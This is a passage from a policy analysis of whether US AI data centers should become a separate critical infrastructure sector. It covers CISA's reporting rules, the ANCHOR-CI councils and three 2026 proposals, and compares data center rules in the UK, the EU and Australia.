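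The draft would cover only some of the losses that matter at a campus. An incident is substantial if, among other things, it causes a serious loss of confidentiality. Stealing a copy of an advanced model's weights should qualify, even though it falls outside the statutory definition of critical infrastructure. The winter storm that took buildings offline at Abilene would not qualify, because nobody broke into a computer system.

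The 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes an incident has happened. If a developer concludes at noon on Monday that someone copied its weights in the spring, its report is due at noon on Thursday. The rule can therefore speed up the government's response to a theft the company has discovered, but it does nothing to reveal an undetected one. On a shared campus such as Abilene, it may also take time to work out who has to report, because an intruder might reach Oracle's systems, OpenAI's or both.

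The final rule may be narrower than the draft. Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good" and said Congress had wanted one reporting rule to replace many rather than add to them. Critics also say it conflicts with dozens of existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). But House appropriators pressed CISA to finish the rule. Most of the dispute is about how broad the rule should be, and even one limited to the largest companies in each sector would cover the owners of gigawatt campuses.

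### A place on the list of systemically important entities

NSM-22 required CISA to list systemically important entities, the organizations whose failure could cause cascading harm across the country. The lead agencies propose candidates. CISA says the list will help the government decide who gets information and other help first. The list also fulfills an older requirement from an executive order on cybersecurity, so it might outlast NSM-22.

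The list covers organizations rather than individual sites, so it may not show how important a particular AI campus is. In October 2025, a faulty change to the system that translates internet names into addresses disrupted one region of Amazon's cloud. Venmo, Delta Air Lines, AT&T, Zoom and some global banks had problems, and Montgomery says the outage may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day. Amazon's ordinary cloud business gives it a strong claim to be on the list. But officials would learn little from that listing about New Carlisle, where Anthropic uses Amazon's chips and their loss might affect a quite different group of users.

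Being ranked as a priority is likely to matter more as CISA concentrates on less infrastructure. Its strategy of October 26, 2026 directs resources to the infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm to security, the economy and public safety. It also puts less weight on preparing for all hazards, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. A campus whose loss would cause failures elsewhere could benefit, while one that merely belongs to the information technology sector could get less help than before, particularly with storms and equipment failures. CISA has not said which services it will reduce.

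### Longer sentences for some computer crimes

Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer prison terms for some computer crimes against critical infrastructure. The guidelines measure the seriousness of a crime in levels. They add two levels if the crime involved a computer that helps run critical infrastructure, or six if it substantially disrupted that infrastructure. Judges must consider the guidelines but may depart from them.

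Under the sentencing guidelines, the increase depends on whether the system is vital to defense, security, the economy or public health, so sector membership does not settle whether it applies. A prosecutor would find it as hard as anyone else to argue that a training campus is critical. The case would be easier if the computers were working for a government agency on national defense, which the guidelines cover separately. Either way, a longer sentence is unlikely to deter foreign intelligence officers who never expect to be tried in the United States.

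### No guards and no security standard

A company in the information technology sector still hires its own guards and calls the local police when someone cuts through the fence, because sector status does not come with government guards.

Sector status also does not by itself set a binding security standard. Under NSM-22, agencies are to use their existing regulatory powers to write minimum requirements, and placing an industry in a sector does not create new powers. A reporting rule is also different from a security standard, since a company can comply by reporting a break-in that better security would have prevented.

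The present administration is unlikely to fill this gap with new rules. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, it names data centers among the infrastructure the country should identify, prioritize and harden, but it also promises to reduce the burden of cyber regulation, as Mondaq's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries* notes. The binding federal rules that data center developers do face come from other areas of law. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists foreign investment reviews, the Justice Department's controls on sensitive data, and export controls. These rules deal with foreign access to American data and technology, which is relevant to theft, but they set no standards for physical defenses such as fences.

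### Responsibility moves to the states while CISA shrinks

In March 2025, the Trump administration began shifting responsibility for critical infrastructure from the federal government to state and local governments. On March 13, the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to hand most of their work on infrastructure risk to the states. A few days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which called on state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness. The order left the details to later policy documents, and the Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that these were still unavailable. A resilience strategy followed in June. *White House Unveils President Trump’s America First Resilience Strategy* describes it as "a return to federalism".

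States and counties are the natural authorities for policing, roads and emergency services, and they know the sites. They are less suited to protecting AI campuses from foreign governments, because no state has a foreign intelligence service and a model developer may have its weights in several states at once. The two states that share Colossus 2 also submitted no new nominations to the federal list of critical assets in the years GAO examined. The order does not reassign the sectors' lead agencies, so NSM-22 and the order now assign responsibility for a campus in partly different ways.

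The federal side of the partnership has meanwhile lost many of its staff. Workforce cuts have affected about a third of CISA's employees, according to Nextgov reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). Montgomery cites the agency's own assessment that 40 percent of posts in key mission areas were vacant, and press reports that the division that dealt with companies and other partners lost as much as 95 percent of its staff. The president's fiscal year 2027 budget proposed cutting another $707 million, which would leave the agency just over $2 billion.

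Montgomery wants a larger CISA, and the proposed budget is not final. Congress resisted the cut the president proposed a year earlier. CISA officials say they can still do their job. Both views are hard to check because the agency never measured how effective its help was. GAO found in 2021 that CISA had not assessed its programs for the communications sector, and GAO's recommendation to do so was still open in April 2026.

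The cuts at CISA weaken the best benefit that sector status offers a campus, which is timely warning about attackers who have hit other organizations. Companies can write their incident reports without CISA's help, but the agency needs staff to read reports from up to 316,000 organizations, notice when two describe the same attacker, and warn the others in time.

### From the old advisory council to ANCHOR-CI

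For nearly twenty years, companies discussed their weaknesses with federal officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). CIPAC was exempt from the federal law that normally requires advisory committees to meet in public and keep public records, so a company could describe a flaw in its defenses without revealing it to attackers. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished CIPAC in March 2025. The oil and gas industry then stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group, and leaders in other sectors canceled meetings, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026).

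The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived on July 1, 2026. CISA manages it. It allows councils for single sectors and also for cross-sector problems, industries that span several sectors, and regions.

Accounts differ on how much legal protection ANCHOR-CI restores. FDD writes that it preserves CIPAC's protections, but Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks the liability protections that had let companies share information without worrying about regulators. They may mean different protections. The government's notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, exempts ANCHOR-CI from the law on advisory committees, so meetings can again be private. But keeping them private doesn't stop regulators or plaintiffs from using what a company has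 disclosed. It also doesn't exempt documents from the Freedom of Information Act, as a former CISA employee explains in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*.

This gap matters to an AI company because investors, customers and several regulators could take an interest if it told a council that an intruder might have reached its model weights. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health sector's information sharing center, told Smart Cities Dive that legal exposure often keeps companies from sharing details of sensitive incidents.

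Industries used to choose their own council representatives. Under ANCHOR-CI, the director of CISA approves or removes members, and the agency can also appoint more as it sees fit. CISA could use this power to add AI developers that rent their computing and might have little voice in a council of data center owners. But the councils only advise, and the reports mention no power to make members disclose information, so a company that distrusts the selection process could share little. FDD therefore urges CISA to publish its criteria and let sectors nominate candidates.

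The new industry councils under ANCHOR-CI look well suited to data centers. CISA could convene one with cloud companies, AI developers, power suppliers and the agencies that deal with each of them, without waiting for the president to create a seventeenth sector. The council would give the industry regular meetings with the government specifically about data centers, which IT-ISAC's private group cannot provide alone. But the Department of Homeland Security set up ANCHOR-CI for two years, so a data center council would lapse in mid-2028 unless the secretary renewed the system.

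## The argument over a separate US sector

A data center council under ANCHOR-CI would leave AI campuses inside the information technology sector. In 2026, two policy groups and a congressional witness went further and proposed a seventeenth sector. They give similar reasons but disagree about how much of the AI industry it should cover.

### Three proposals

The narrowest proposal covers only data centers that run AI. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (June 2026) asks President Trump to make them a critical infrastructure sector by amending or replacing NSM-22, with CISA as the lead agency. To limit the sector to the largest sites, it recommends the size threshold in Executive Order 14318, a 2025 order that speeds up federal permits for data centers. That threshold is more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, about a tenth of what a gigawatt campus draws, so the sector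 would include many sites far smaller than New Carlisle or Abilene.

At a House hearing on April 29, Mark Montgomery suggested a sector that combines data centers with cloud providers, because the same companies often own both, CyberScoop reported. In his written testimony (Montgomery, 2026), he asked Congress to make space systems the seventeenth sector, led by NASA. For data centers and cloud computing, he asked only that CISA explain where they fit, so that Congress can judge whether they need stronger support.

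The broadest proposal, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August, covers the whole AI industry. The proposed sector would include AI models, the data centers that run them, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It would also include fiber lines and power plants that companies built specifically for AI computing. CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would then decide which organizations belong in it by assessing AI systems' capability, use and potential for harm.

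| Proposal | Coverage | Lead agency | Coverage at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Security Project | AI data centers above a size threshold | CISA | Owners and operators of the site |
| Montgomery | Data centers and cloud providers | Not stated | The same companies, plus Oracle's other cloud business |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Models, data centers, chips and delivery platforms | Left open in the paper | The same companies, plus OpenAI and Nvidia |

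At Abilene, a thief would want OpenAI's model weights, but OpenAI only uses the computers there, so a sector for data centers alone might leave OpenAI out. A sector that combines data centers with cloud providers is better suited to dealing with loss of service, because a cloud company can move work from a failed campus to its other sites. A sector covering the whole AI industry would include OpenAI, but it would also include chip designers that have no campus to guard.

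### The hearing of April 29, 2026

The hearing examined whether the Department of Homeland Security has the powers, money and structure to defend the communications and information technology sectors. The House Homeland Security Committee's notice, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks* (2026), lists four witnesses, none of them from a data center operator, an AI developer or the government.

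Accounts of the hearing differ on how much support a new sector had. Representative Vince Fong asked whether Congress should copy the United Kingdom, which treats data centers as a separate sector. MeriTalk reports that all four witnesses agreed that it should. According to CyberScoop, Scott Algeier of IT-ISAC took no position on a separate designation, which fits his remark that data centers were already part of critical infrastructure discussions.

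The other two witnesses gave reasons that do not clearly require a new sector. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade group for broadband companies, saw a benefit in having data centers "work together as a unique coordinating council". CISA can now set up such a council under ANCHOR-CI. Samuel Visner, who chairs the space industry's information sharing center, agreed with Montgomery and said the country must find a way to regard data centers as part of its critical infrastructure. Data centers already have that status through the information technology sector, but Visner evidently wanted them to get more attention than that status has brought.

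Much of the testimony was about how well CISA does its current job, which staff cuts had made harder, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026). Adding another sector would not solve that problem.

### The argument in four steps

The argument for a new sector roughly follows CISA's own criteria:

1. AI data centers, or AI companies, form a coherent group.
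2. They face risks that other industries do not.
3. No federal agency is responsible for those risks.
4. A separate sector would make one agency responsible and improve security.

### Data centers already have a sector

AI data centers clearly resemble one another, but a separate sector also requires a sensible line between them and other data centers. Amazon runs both AI chips and ordinary cloud services, often for the same customers. Under the American Security Project's plan, Amazon's New Carlisle campus would move to the new sector, while many of the company's other data centers would stay in information technology. If an intruder broke into a system that Amazon uses to manage both groups, the incident would affect two sectors. Montgomery's combined sector would avoid this split.

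Supporters can reply that the information technology sector is too vague. According to a September article in the legal publication Law360, companies still struggle to tell whether they belong to any of the 16 sectors, and so whether the coming rule on reporting cyberattacks is likely to cover them. Making AI data centers their own sector would remove this doubt for their owners. CISA could also remove it by publishing a clear definition of the information technology sector, which is close to what Montgomery requests.

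The claim that no agency is responsible is weaker. The American Security Project writes that no federal agency has the job of analyzing new risks to data centers, coordinating with the industry and leading the response to an attack, but also that data centers fall under several sectors with different lead agencies. The second description is more accurate, and the problem it identifies is divided responsibility. But CISA already leads the two sectors that fit data centers best and would also lead the proposed one, so a campus owner would deal with the same agency as before.

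Responsibility is more seriously divided over the water and power a campus needs. A large data center can use up to five million gallons of water a day, according to the American Security Project. Most of the water systems serving the main data center clusters are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with few IT staff, so a hacker might stop a well-guarded campus by attacking a small town's waterworks. CISA is responsible for the computers and the Environmental Protection Agency for the water, but no federal body is responsible for the dependence of one on the other.

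A new sector would not change this, because the waterworks would stay in the water sector. The American Security Project separately recommends a permanent group of the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and AI data centers to map dependencies and run joint exercises. The agencies could form that group without adding to the present 16 sectors. The Department of Homeland Security did something similar in 2018, when it created a supply chain task force with the information technology and communications industries. The task force expired in January 2026, and in April Montgomery said the department had still not acted.

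### The refusal of space and the bioeconomy

The Biden administration considered adding new sectors when it wrote NSM-22. Space systems had strong support. In 2023, Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank continuing the work of a commission created by Congress, argued that adversaries had already attacked space systems, that other sectors depended on them, and that they had unusual technical features. It also noted that much of their ground equipment was abroad. CISA had proposed that the government evaluate both space and the bioeconomy (industries based on biological research and production).

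In its April 2024 memorandum, the administration declined to create separate sectors for space and the bioeconomy. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials said a separate space sector did not make sense because space was already so much a part of many existing sectors. They also found the risks to the bioeconomy insufficiently distinct to justify its own sector. Some experts were disappointed that the memorandum did not make cloud computing a sector either.

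Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI differs from both industries. Space and the bioeconomy already had regulators for their main activities, it argues, while no authority covers the risks of AI on the necessary scale. It also lists four dangers that it considers unique to AI:

- Attackers can poison the data used to train a model.
- They can steal the model's weights.
- They can imitate a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation.
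- Because many products use the same few models, a flaw in one can affect all of them.

Officials refused to create a space sector, objecting that space was spread across many sectors. The point about regulators does not address that objection, and Americans for Responsible Innovation describes AI in much the same way, as interwoven with public and private services. Montgomery, defending a space sector, answers the objection more directly by arguing that a technology spread across many sectors especially needs someone to coordinate its security. But that argument would also justify a sector for databases, operating systems or any other technology that nearly everyone uses.

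The four dangers are good evidence that AI models have unusual risks, but weaker evidence that the buildings do. Distillation works through the same service that ordinary customers use, and poisoned data can enter a training set long before the data reaches a campus. A sector for data centers alone would include few of the people able to prevent either. Theft of weights is more relevant to the campus because the weights are stored on its machines.

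Most of the physical dangers in the American Security Project's account, such as disloyal employees, storms and power failures, also threaten ordinary data centers. The largest AI sites differ more in the harm they can do to the grid. An attacker who controlled the scheduling of computing work could make one site's demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which might start a chain of failures. Data centers have disconnected unexpectedly from the eastern and Texas grids, so grid operators have changed how they model and monitor them. The energy sector is therefore already dealing with this risk, though an AI sector could help by getting data center owners to cooperate.

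The case for distinct risks is strongest for the AI industry as a whole, but that is also the hardest group to define. AI data centers are much easier to define, though most of their risks are familiar.

### Who would lead

The American Security Project chooses CISA. The paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation does not choose an agency, but its co-author Jessica Maksimov favors CISA in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Her reasons are that CISA already coordinates across the government, has experience with other sectors and deals with cyber problems that affect several industries at once.

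Agencies other than CISA could also lead the sector. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that the Commerce and Treasury Departments had taken more prominent roles in AI policy under President Trump, and he expects agencies to fight over the lead role. Hayden took part in the attempt to create a space sector and found that every agency had to accept the choice of lead agency before the documents could go through. The National Security Agency (NSA) is another candidate for at least part of the work, since it knows more than CISA about foreign spies. None of these agencies is an obvious replacement for CISA, because Commerce leads none of the 16 current sectors, Treasury leads only financial services, and companies may hesitate to show their weaknesses to an intelligence agency.

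CISA's difficulties weaken its claim. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had a diminished role in the government's response to AI-assisted cyberattacks. The president's budget for fiscal year 2027 would cut funding for its work with outside partners by $58 million, or 65 percent, according to Montgomery. Congress may not agree. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Senate appropriators recommended about $2.68 billion for CISA in November, well above the president's request.

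The agency is also hiring again, and in September it was preparing to bring in about 250 people (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). But acting director Nick Andersen wants infrastructure experts with broad knowledge. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," he told reporters (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). This is sensible for a small agency that serves many industries, but it means a new AI sector might not get its own specialists, which is one of the main things its supporters want.

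Montgomery's plan for space suggests a compromise. NASA would lead because of its technical knowledge but would have no power to regulate. One subgroup would cover the military and intelligence agencies, and another would cover civilian satellite communications. An AI sector could similarly separate technical leadership from secret intelligence work, but the president would still have to choose which agency leads.

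### How much a new sector would add

Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually be designated critical infrastructure. But he warned CyberScoop against telling a new AI sector to work like the others, because the existing 16 are "all over the place" in how they function. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also says that the system's boundaries are unclear and that agencies and companies are unevenly committed to it. Mercatus mainly objects to using the system to regulate AI, so its criticism applies less to a sector that only organizes meetings and warnings.

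The communications sector already has critical infrastructure status, yet its public plan is outdated, which shows how little the status can guarantee. The recent cuts at CISA are only part of the reason. According to Montgomery, GAO had already found in 2023 that lead agencies had too little money for their duties.

Hayden says designation gives companies incident response, cybersecurity software, access to federal monitoring systems and real-time threat intelligence, often for free. Companies in the information technology sector can already ask CISA for help, so the relevant benefit is what a separate AI sector would add. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects a separate sector to bring an AI risk plan every two years, intelligence assessments of threats to the industry, a list of systemically important AI companies and common security standards.

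Few of these measures need a new sector. The president could already order an intelligence assessment, and NSM-22 already requires a list of systemically important entities. Binding standards would probably need new legislation whichever sector AI belongs to. Americans for Responsible Innovation separately asks Congress to have CISA create a task force to audit AI data centers and develop enforceable standards. CyberScoop reported in February that CISA was also planning an information sharing center for AI.

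Supporters could fairly answer that agencies often neglect work until it becomes someone's official duty. With a separate sector, Congress could ask one official why the AI plan was late, and the agency could request money specifically for it. In the information technology sector, AI campuses compete for attention with every other kind of computing business. This advantage is real, but the record of the communications plan suggests it is modest.

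### A whole industry or a few dozen sites

A sector can be useful even if it has few sites. The nuclear sector, for example, includes fewer than 60 operating power plants, along with research reactors, radioactive materials and waste. But nuclear plants have strict security mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires it as a condition of their licenses. AI campuses would need a law imposing similar requirements to get similar protection.

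Some protection depends on knowing exactly which sites matter. If CISA learned that a hostile group planned to fly explosive drones into cooling plants at the largest AI campuses, it would need to reach perhaps a dozen owners and developers that day, along with the police near each site. A current list of companies, sites and emergency contacts would be more useful than membership of a sector with hundreds of organizations, because most chip designers and software firms could do nothing with the warning.

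The list of systemically important entities could supply the company names without a new sector. It does not identify individual campuses or give their owners a place to meet, but CISA could add a confidential list of sites and convene the owners under ANCHOR-CI. Hayden says ANCHOR-CI also lets the agency's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Developers that rent their computing should be on the list too, because otherwise a warning about stolen weights might reach Oracle before OpenAI.

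Officials drawing up a short list may leave out a company that has grown quickly or a small supplier that every large campus depends on, and companies just below the cutoff may get no warning. An industry-wide sector would be better for handling a flaw in a model that thousands of businesses use, since the government would have to reach developers, cloud companies and software firms together. The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore makes more sense as a response to the country's dependence on AI than as a way to protect a few dozen campuses.

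The American Security Project comes closer to addressing the concern about large sites, but its 100-megawatt threshold measures electricity use, not what the public would lose if a site failed. A campus that trains experimental models might qualify while a smaller data center serving hospitals did not. CISA would still have to decide which sites to help first, and it could do that without creating a separate sector.

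### Congress and the administration in late 2026

The government has not created a seventeenth sector for AI, and the bills that come closest would not create one either. The American Security Project offers H.R. 5927, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act, as an alternative to action by the president. The bill would extend Defense Production Act powers to designated AI infrastructure projects. Those powers let the government give priority to orders for important goods, which could help a company get scarce equipment for a campus.

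On November 10, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a newer bill on dangerous models, the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to let the NSA examine powerful models before release. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

CISA is relying less on sectors to set priorities. In September, Andersen said the government cannot protect every system equally and must use its limited resources against the worst potential consequences, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*. Reports of those remarks do not show him taking a position on an AI sector.

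Andersen had been more specific earlier in the year. GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that he described AI as something "generated and derived" from critical infrastructure, while the things that make it work, such as data centers and communications networks, were "probably critical". He also said CISA was moving away from broad sectors toward the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most damage. His view gives little support to a sector covering the whole AI industry, and more to protecting the most important campuses through a list of critical systems.

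Andersen may not be in charge long enough to carry this out. The White House had not named a permanent director by November 2, and his legal time limit as acting director was running out (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*). CISA has also begun a yearlong review of its capabilities, which *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes as part of rebuilding after the staff cuts. In any case, the president decides whether to create a new sector, and the administration's review of NSM-22 gives him a chance to make that decision without waiting for Congress.

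## Designation in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

American supporters of a separate sector often point to the United Kingdom, which gave data centers their own critical infrastructure status in 2024. The European Union and Australia had already passed laws that cover data centers. The rules in all three places could apply to a gigawatt AI campus, although none of the three governments wrote them with such campuses in mind.

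### The British designation of 2024

On September 12, 2024, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that data centers were now critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. They were the first addition in almost a decade, after defense and space. The US government later refused to make space a separate critical infrastructure sector. The British designation also covers cloud operators, so on a shared campus it would apply to more than the owner of the buildings.

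In its announcement, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, the UK government promised the industry a dedicated team of senior officials to watch for threats. The team would give operators priority access to the security agencies and coordinate access to the emergency services during an incident. It could help where local police are poorly prepared, a problem Paul Goldenberg described in the United States. But it adds no police officers, and the government did not offer guards.

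Some of the other promised benefits are doubtful. The government expected the new status to deter cyber criminals but did not explain how, and an extortionist might prefer a site whose owner cannot tolerate an outage. Kyle also cited that summer's CrowdStrike failure, which disrupted software at 60 percent of family doctors' practices. A faulty update to security software on customers' own computers caused the failure, so better-protected data centers would not have prevented it.

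The new status did not oblige owners to do anything. Eighteen months later, *Data centres*, a UK government policy paper updated in March 2026, stated that data centers still had no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or resilience. As an example of the danger, it described how two data centers serving a National Health Service trust failed during a heat wave in July 2022, which took down most clinical computer systems at three hospitals. It also noted that ten operators earn 80 percent of the industry's revenue. The government needed a new law to set such requirements.

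### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In November 2025, the UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend 2018 regulations that cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services. The House of Commons passed the bill on June 16, 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and the House of Lords then amended it. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24 and that the Lords were due to take up the bill again on December 7.

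As of early December 2026, the bill is not yet law. Even after it passes, the data center rules will not take effect until further regulations are made, and the government must consult on those regulations first.

The bill covers data centers whose computing equipment can draw at least one megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner's business. According to explanatory notes published by the Northern Ireland Assembly (2025), one reason for these thresholds is alignment with European practice. A gigawatt campus would be covered even if it only trained models for its owner, since its capacity would be 100 times the higher threshold.

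Critics in Parliament doubted that size was the right test. Alison Griffiths, a member of the committee examining the bill, objected that a data center's capacity does not show how critical it is, since a large site kept as a backup may matter less than a small one on which many services depend. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that capacity was only a proxy and that regulators could designate a smaller data center as a "critical supplier" to an essential service, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). In August, Baroness Kidron proposed a more direct solution in the Lords, an amendment that would let the regulator cover any data center, whatever its size, whose failure would seriously harm the economy or daily life. It appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*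 (2026).

A data center that a hospital runs for itself would come under the new rules only at 10 megawatts or more, but the hospital already has security duties under the 2018 regulations.

The bill originally made both Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the technology secretary responsible for regulating data centers. Operators complained that this would add complexity and make it less clear who was accountable, so the government made Ofcom the sole regulator. A British campus owner would then have one regulator to deal with, a clearer arrangement than the American one that Representative Ogles criticized.

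### What British operators would have to do

Under the new law, operators would have three months after designation to register with Ofcom. They would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their computer systems and keep their services running. Ofcom could demand information, interview staff, enter premises and order interim security measures.

An operator would also have to notify Ofcom of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. The planned criteria for data centers are broader than those in CISA's draft reporting rule because they include disruptions that don't involve a cyberattack, as well as near misses. A storm like the one that took buildings offline at Abilene would probably count in Britain, whereas CISA's draft would exclude it. Theft of model weights would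 probably also count in Britain, as a serious breach of the systems' security.

The operator must also tell customers who are likely to have suffered harm. At a campus like Abilene, the owner of the chips might have to warn the AI developer that an intruder may have accessed its model weights. The data center rules apply to whoever provides the building and its power, cooling and security, so they might not cover the developer. In that case, the developer would have duties only if it fell into another category, such as cloud services or critical suppliers.

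For serious breaches, including failures of security or reporting, the maximum fine would be £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For lesser breaches it would be £10 million or 2 percent. The UK government's *Enforcement* (2025) explains that the old flat maximum of £17 million was too low because a large company might save money by breaking the rules and paying the fine. Ministers still have to define turnover, and they intend to limit it to an amount proportionate to the services regulated in Britain. If that amount were £2 billion, the maximum fine for a serious breach would be £80 million.

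### Physical security and government orders in Britain

The British rules cover physical dangers only where they threaten the computer systems behind the service. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* gives the example of an intruder who gets into a building and damages equipment. Power failures and human error also count. An owner would have to consider fences and access controls, but no regulation yet specifies how strong they must be. Ministers could later make regulations to strengthen security at the sites that house the systems, according to the *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*.

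The UK government's detailed help with physical security currently consists of advice. In its published guidance, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises data center owners to assess physical, personnel and cyber risks together and to assume that a cyber intrusion is inevitable. It also offers staff training in recognizing suspicious behavior.

The bill would let the technology secretary give orders to a regulated company when national security is at risk, and the company would have to carry them out itself. Opening the Lords debate in July, the minister called this power a last resort and gave the example of ordering an organization to remove an intruder from its network, according to a Westminster Brief transcript.

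The bill exempts data centers run by the intelligence agencies. It also exempts commercial services that handle the government's secret or top secret information, so if a campus did both classified and ordinary work, Ofcom's rules could cover only the ordinary work.

Under the Data Centre Covenant of October 28, 2026, Britain can also move a data center that it judges "strategic" toward the front of the line for grid power. In return, the site must pass five tests, including one on security. According to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), the security test includes sharing information with the government, providing secure computing for public services and exceeding baseline cyber standards. The government has not yet settled what "strategic" means, but a gigawatt campus would be an obvious candidate, because the government estimates that the country needs six gigawatts of AI data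 centers by 2030, about three times the capacity of all its data centers today.

### The two European directives

The European Union protects critical infrastructure through two directives adopted in December 2022, which member states must write into national law. The NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers other disruption, such as sabotage and natural disasters. Both list data center providers, but most of the providers' duties come from NIS2.

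NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and large companies, which means those with roughly 50 employees or more, or over €10 million in turnover and assets, regardless of the size of the site. The directive's preamble excludes data centers that a company runs only for its own purposes. A campus that a developer owned and used only to train its own models might therefore fall outside the data center category, unless the developer was covered as another kind of provider.

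Companies under NIS2 must manage risks to their computer systems and to "the physical environment of those systems". A European Commission regulation of October 2024 applies this duty to data center providers, who must secure the perimeter, control entry, monitor the premises for intruders and prepare for failures of power and other utilities. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Under the regulation, unauthorized physical access to a data center can be a significant incident even if the service never stops. For large providers, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

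The Critical Entities Resilience Directive gave EU member states until July 17, 2026, to identify the organizations whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. A power company identified this way must assess its risks and take resilience measures. The directive suggests fences, barriers and perimeter monitoring. Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure companies, including data center operators, from these duties because the NIS2 Directive already covers their security. Member states may impose stricter national rules.

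The exemption removes some help as well as some duties. The same part of the directive lets a critical company ask the authorities, in justified cases, to check the criminal records of people in sensitive roles. The directive does not give data center providers this option, although disloyal employees are among the most likely thieves of model weights. The providers have to rely on national law or their own checks.

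When a company reports an incident under European law, the national authority or response team must reply with initial feedback, if possible within 24 hours of the early warning. The response team must also provide further technical support if the company asks for it. Member states must support the organizations they have identified as critical, for example with guidance, training and exercises. They may also provide public money where the public interest justifies it and state aid rules allow it.

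### Australia's power to step in

Australia's Parliament passed the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act in 2018 and added a data storage or processing sector in 2021. Whether a data center counts as a critical asset depends mainly on its customers. The operator must use it wholly or primarily to provide commercial services to government bodies, or to handle important data for the owners of other critical assets, and must know that it is serving such a customer. Important data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people.

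The act requires the owner of another critical asset, such as a hospital or a bank, to tell its data provider when the provider is handling this kind of data. This addresses the hidden dependencies that the American priority list can miss. It may work less well for AI, because a bank would tell the AI company it pays, while the campus that runs the model might belong to someone else.

Australia requires operators of critical data centers to tell the government who owns and runs them. Operators must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly disrupts essential services, and within 72 hours if the effects are less severe. They must also keep a written risk management program covering cyber attacks, staff, suppliers, physical intrusion and natural hazards, and submit an annual report approved by the board. The program rules require operators to restrict access to the most important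 equipment, respond to intrusions and test whether their security works. Sites with the government's highest certification for hosting government data are exempt from the program requirement.

The act's most unusual feature is the government's power to intervene. Suppose hackers take control of the cooling at a data center that serves hospitals, and the operator cannot remove them. The home affairs minister can first authorize an order for the operator to hand over information, then one for it to take specific action. If neither would work, the minister can authorize the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to enter the operator's systems and remove the hackers itself. The prime minister and the defense minister must agree to this last step.

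The government may intervene only if the incident poses a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defense or security, no other regulatory system could provide an effective response, and the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the problem. Amendments in 2024 extended the power to give orders to cover other emergencies, such as floods or physical sabotage, but the agency itself can still step in only after a cyber incident. The power to step in therefore lets the government take over the defense of a computer network, but not a site's physical security.

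### The three systems compared

| | United Kingdom (bill not yet law) | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Data centers of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if used only by the owner | Medium-sized and large providers, but not in-house data centers | Data centers that mainly serve government or other critical assets |
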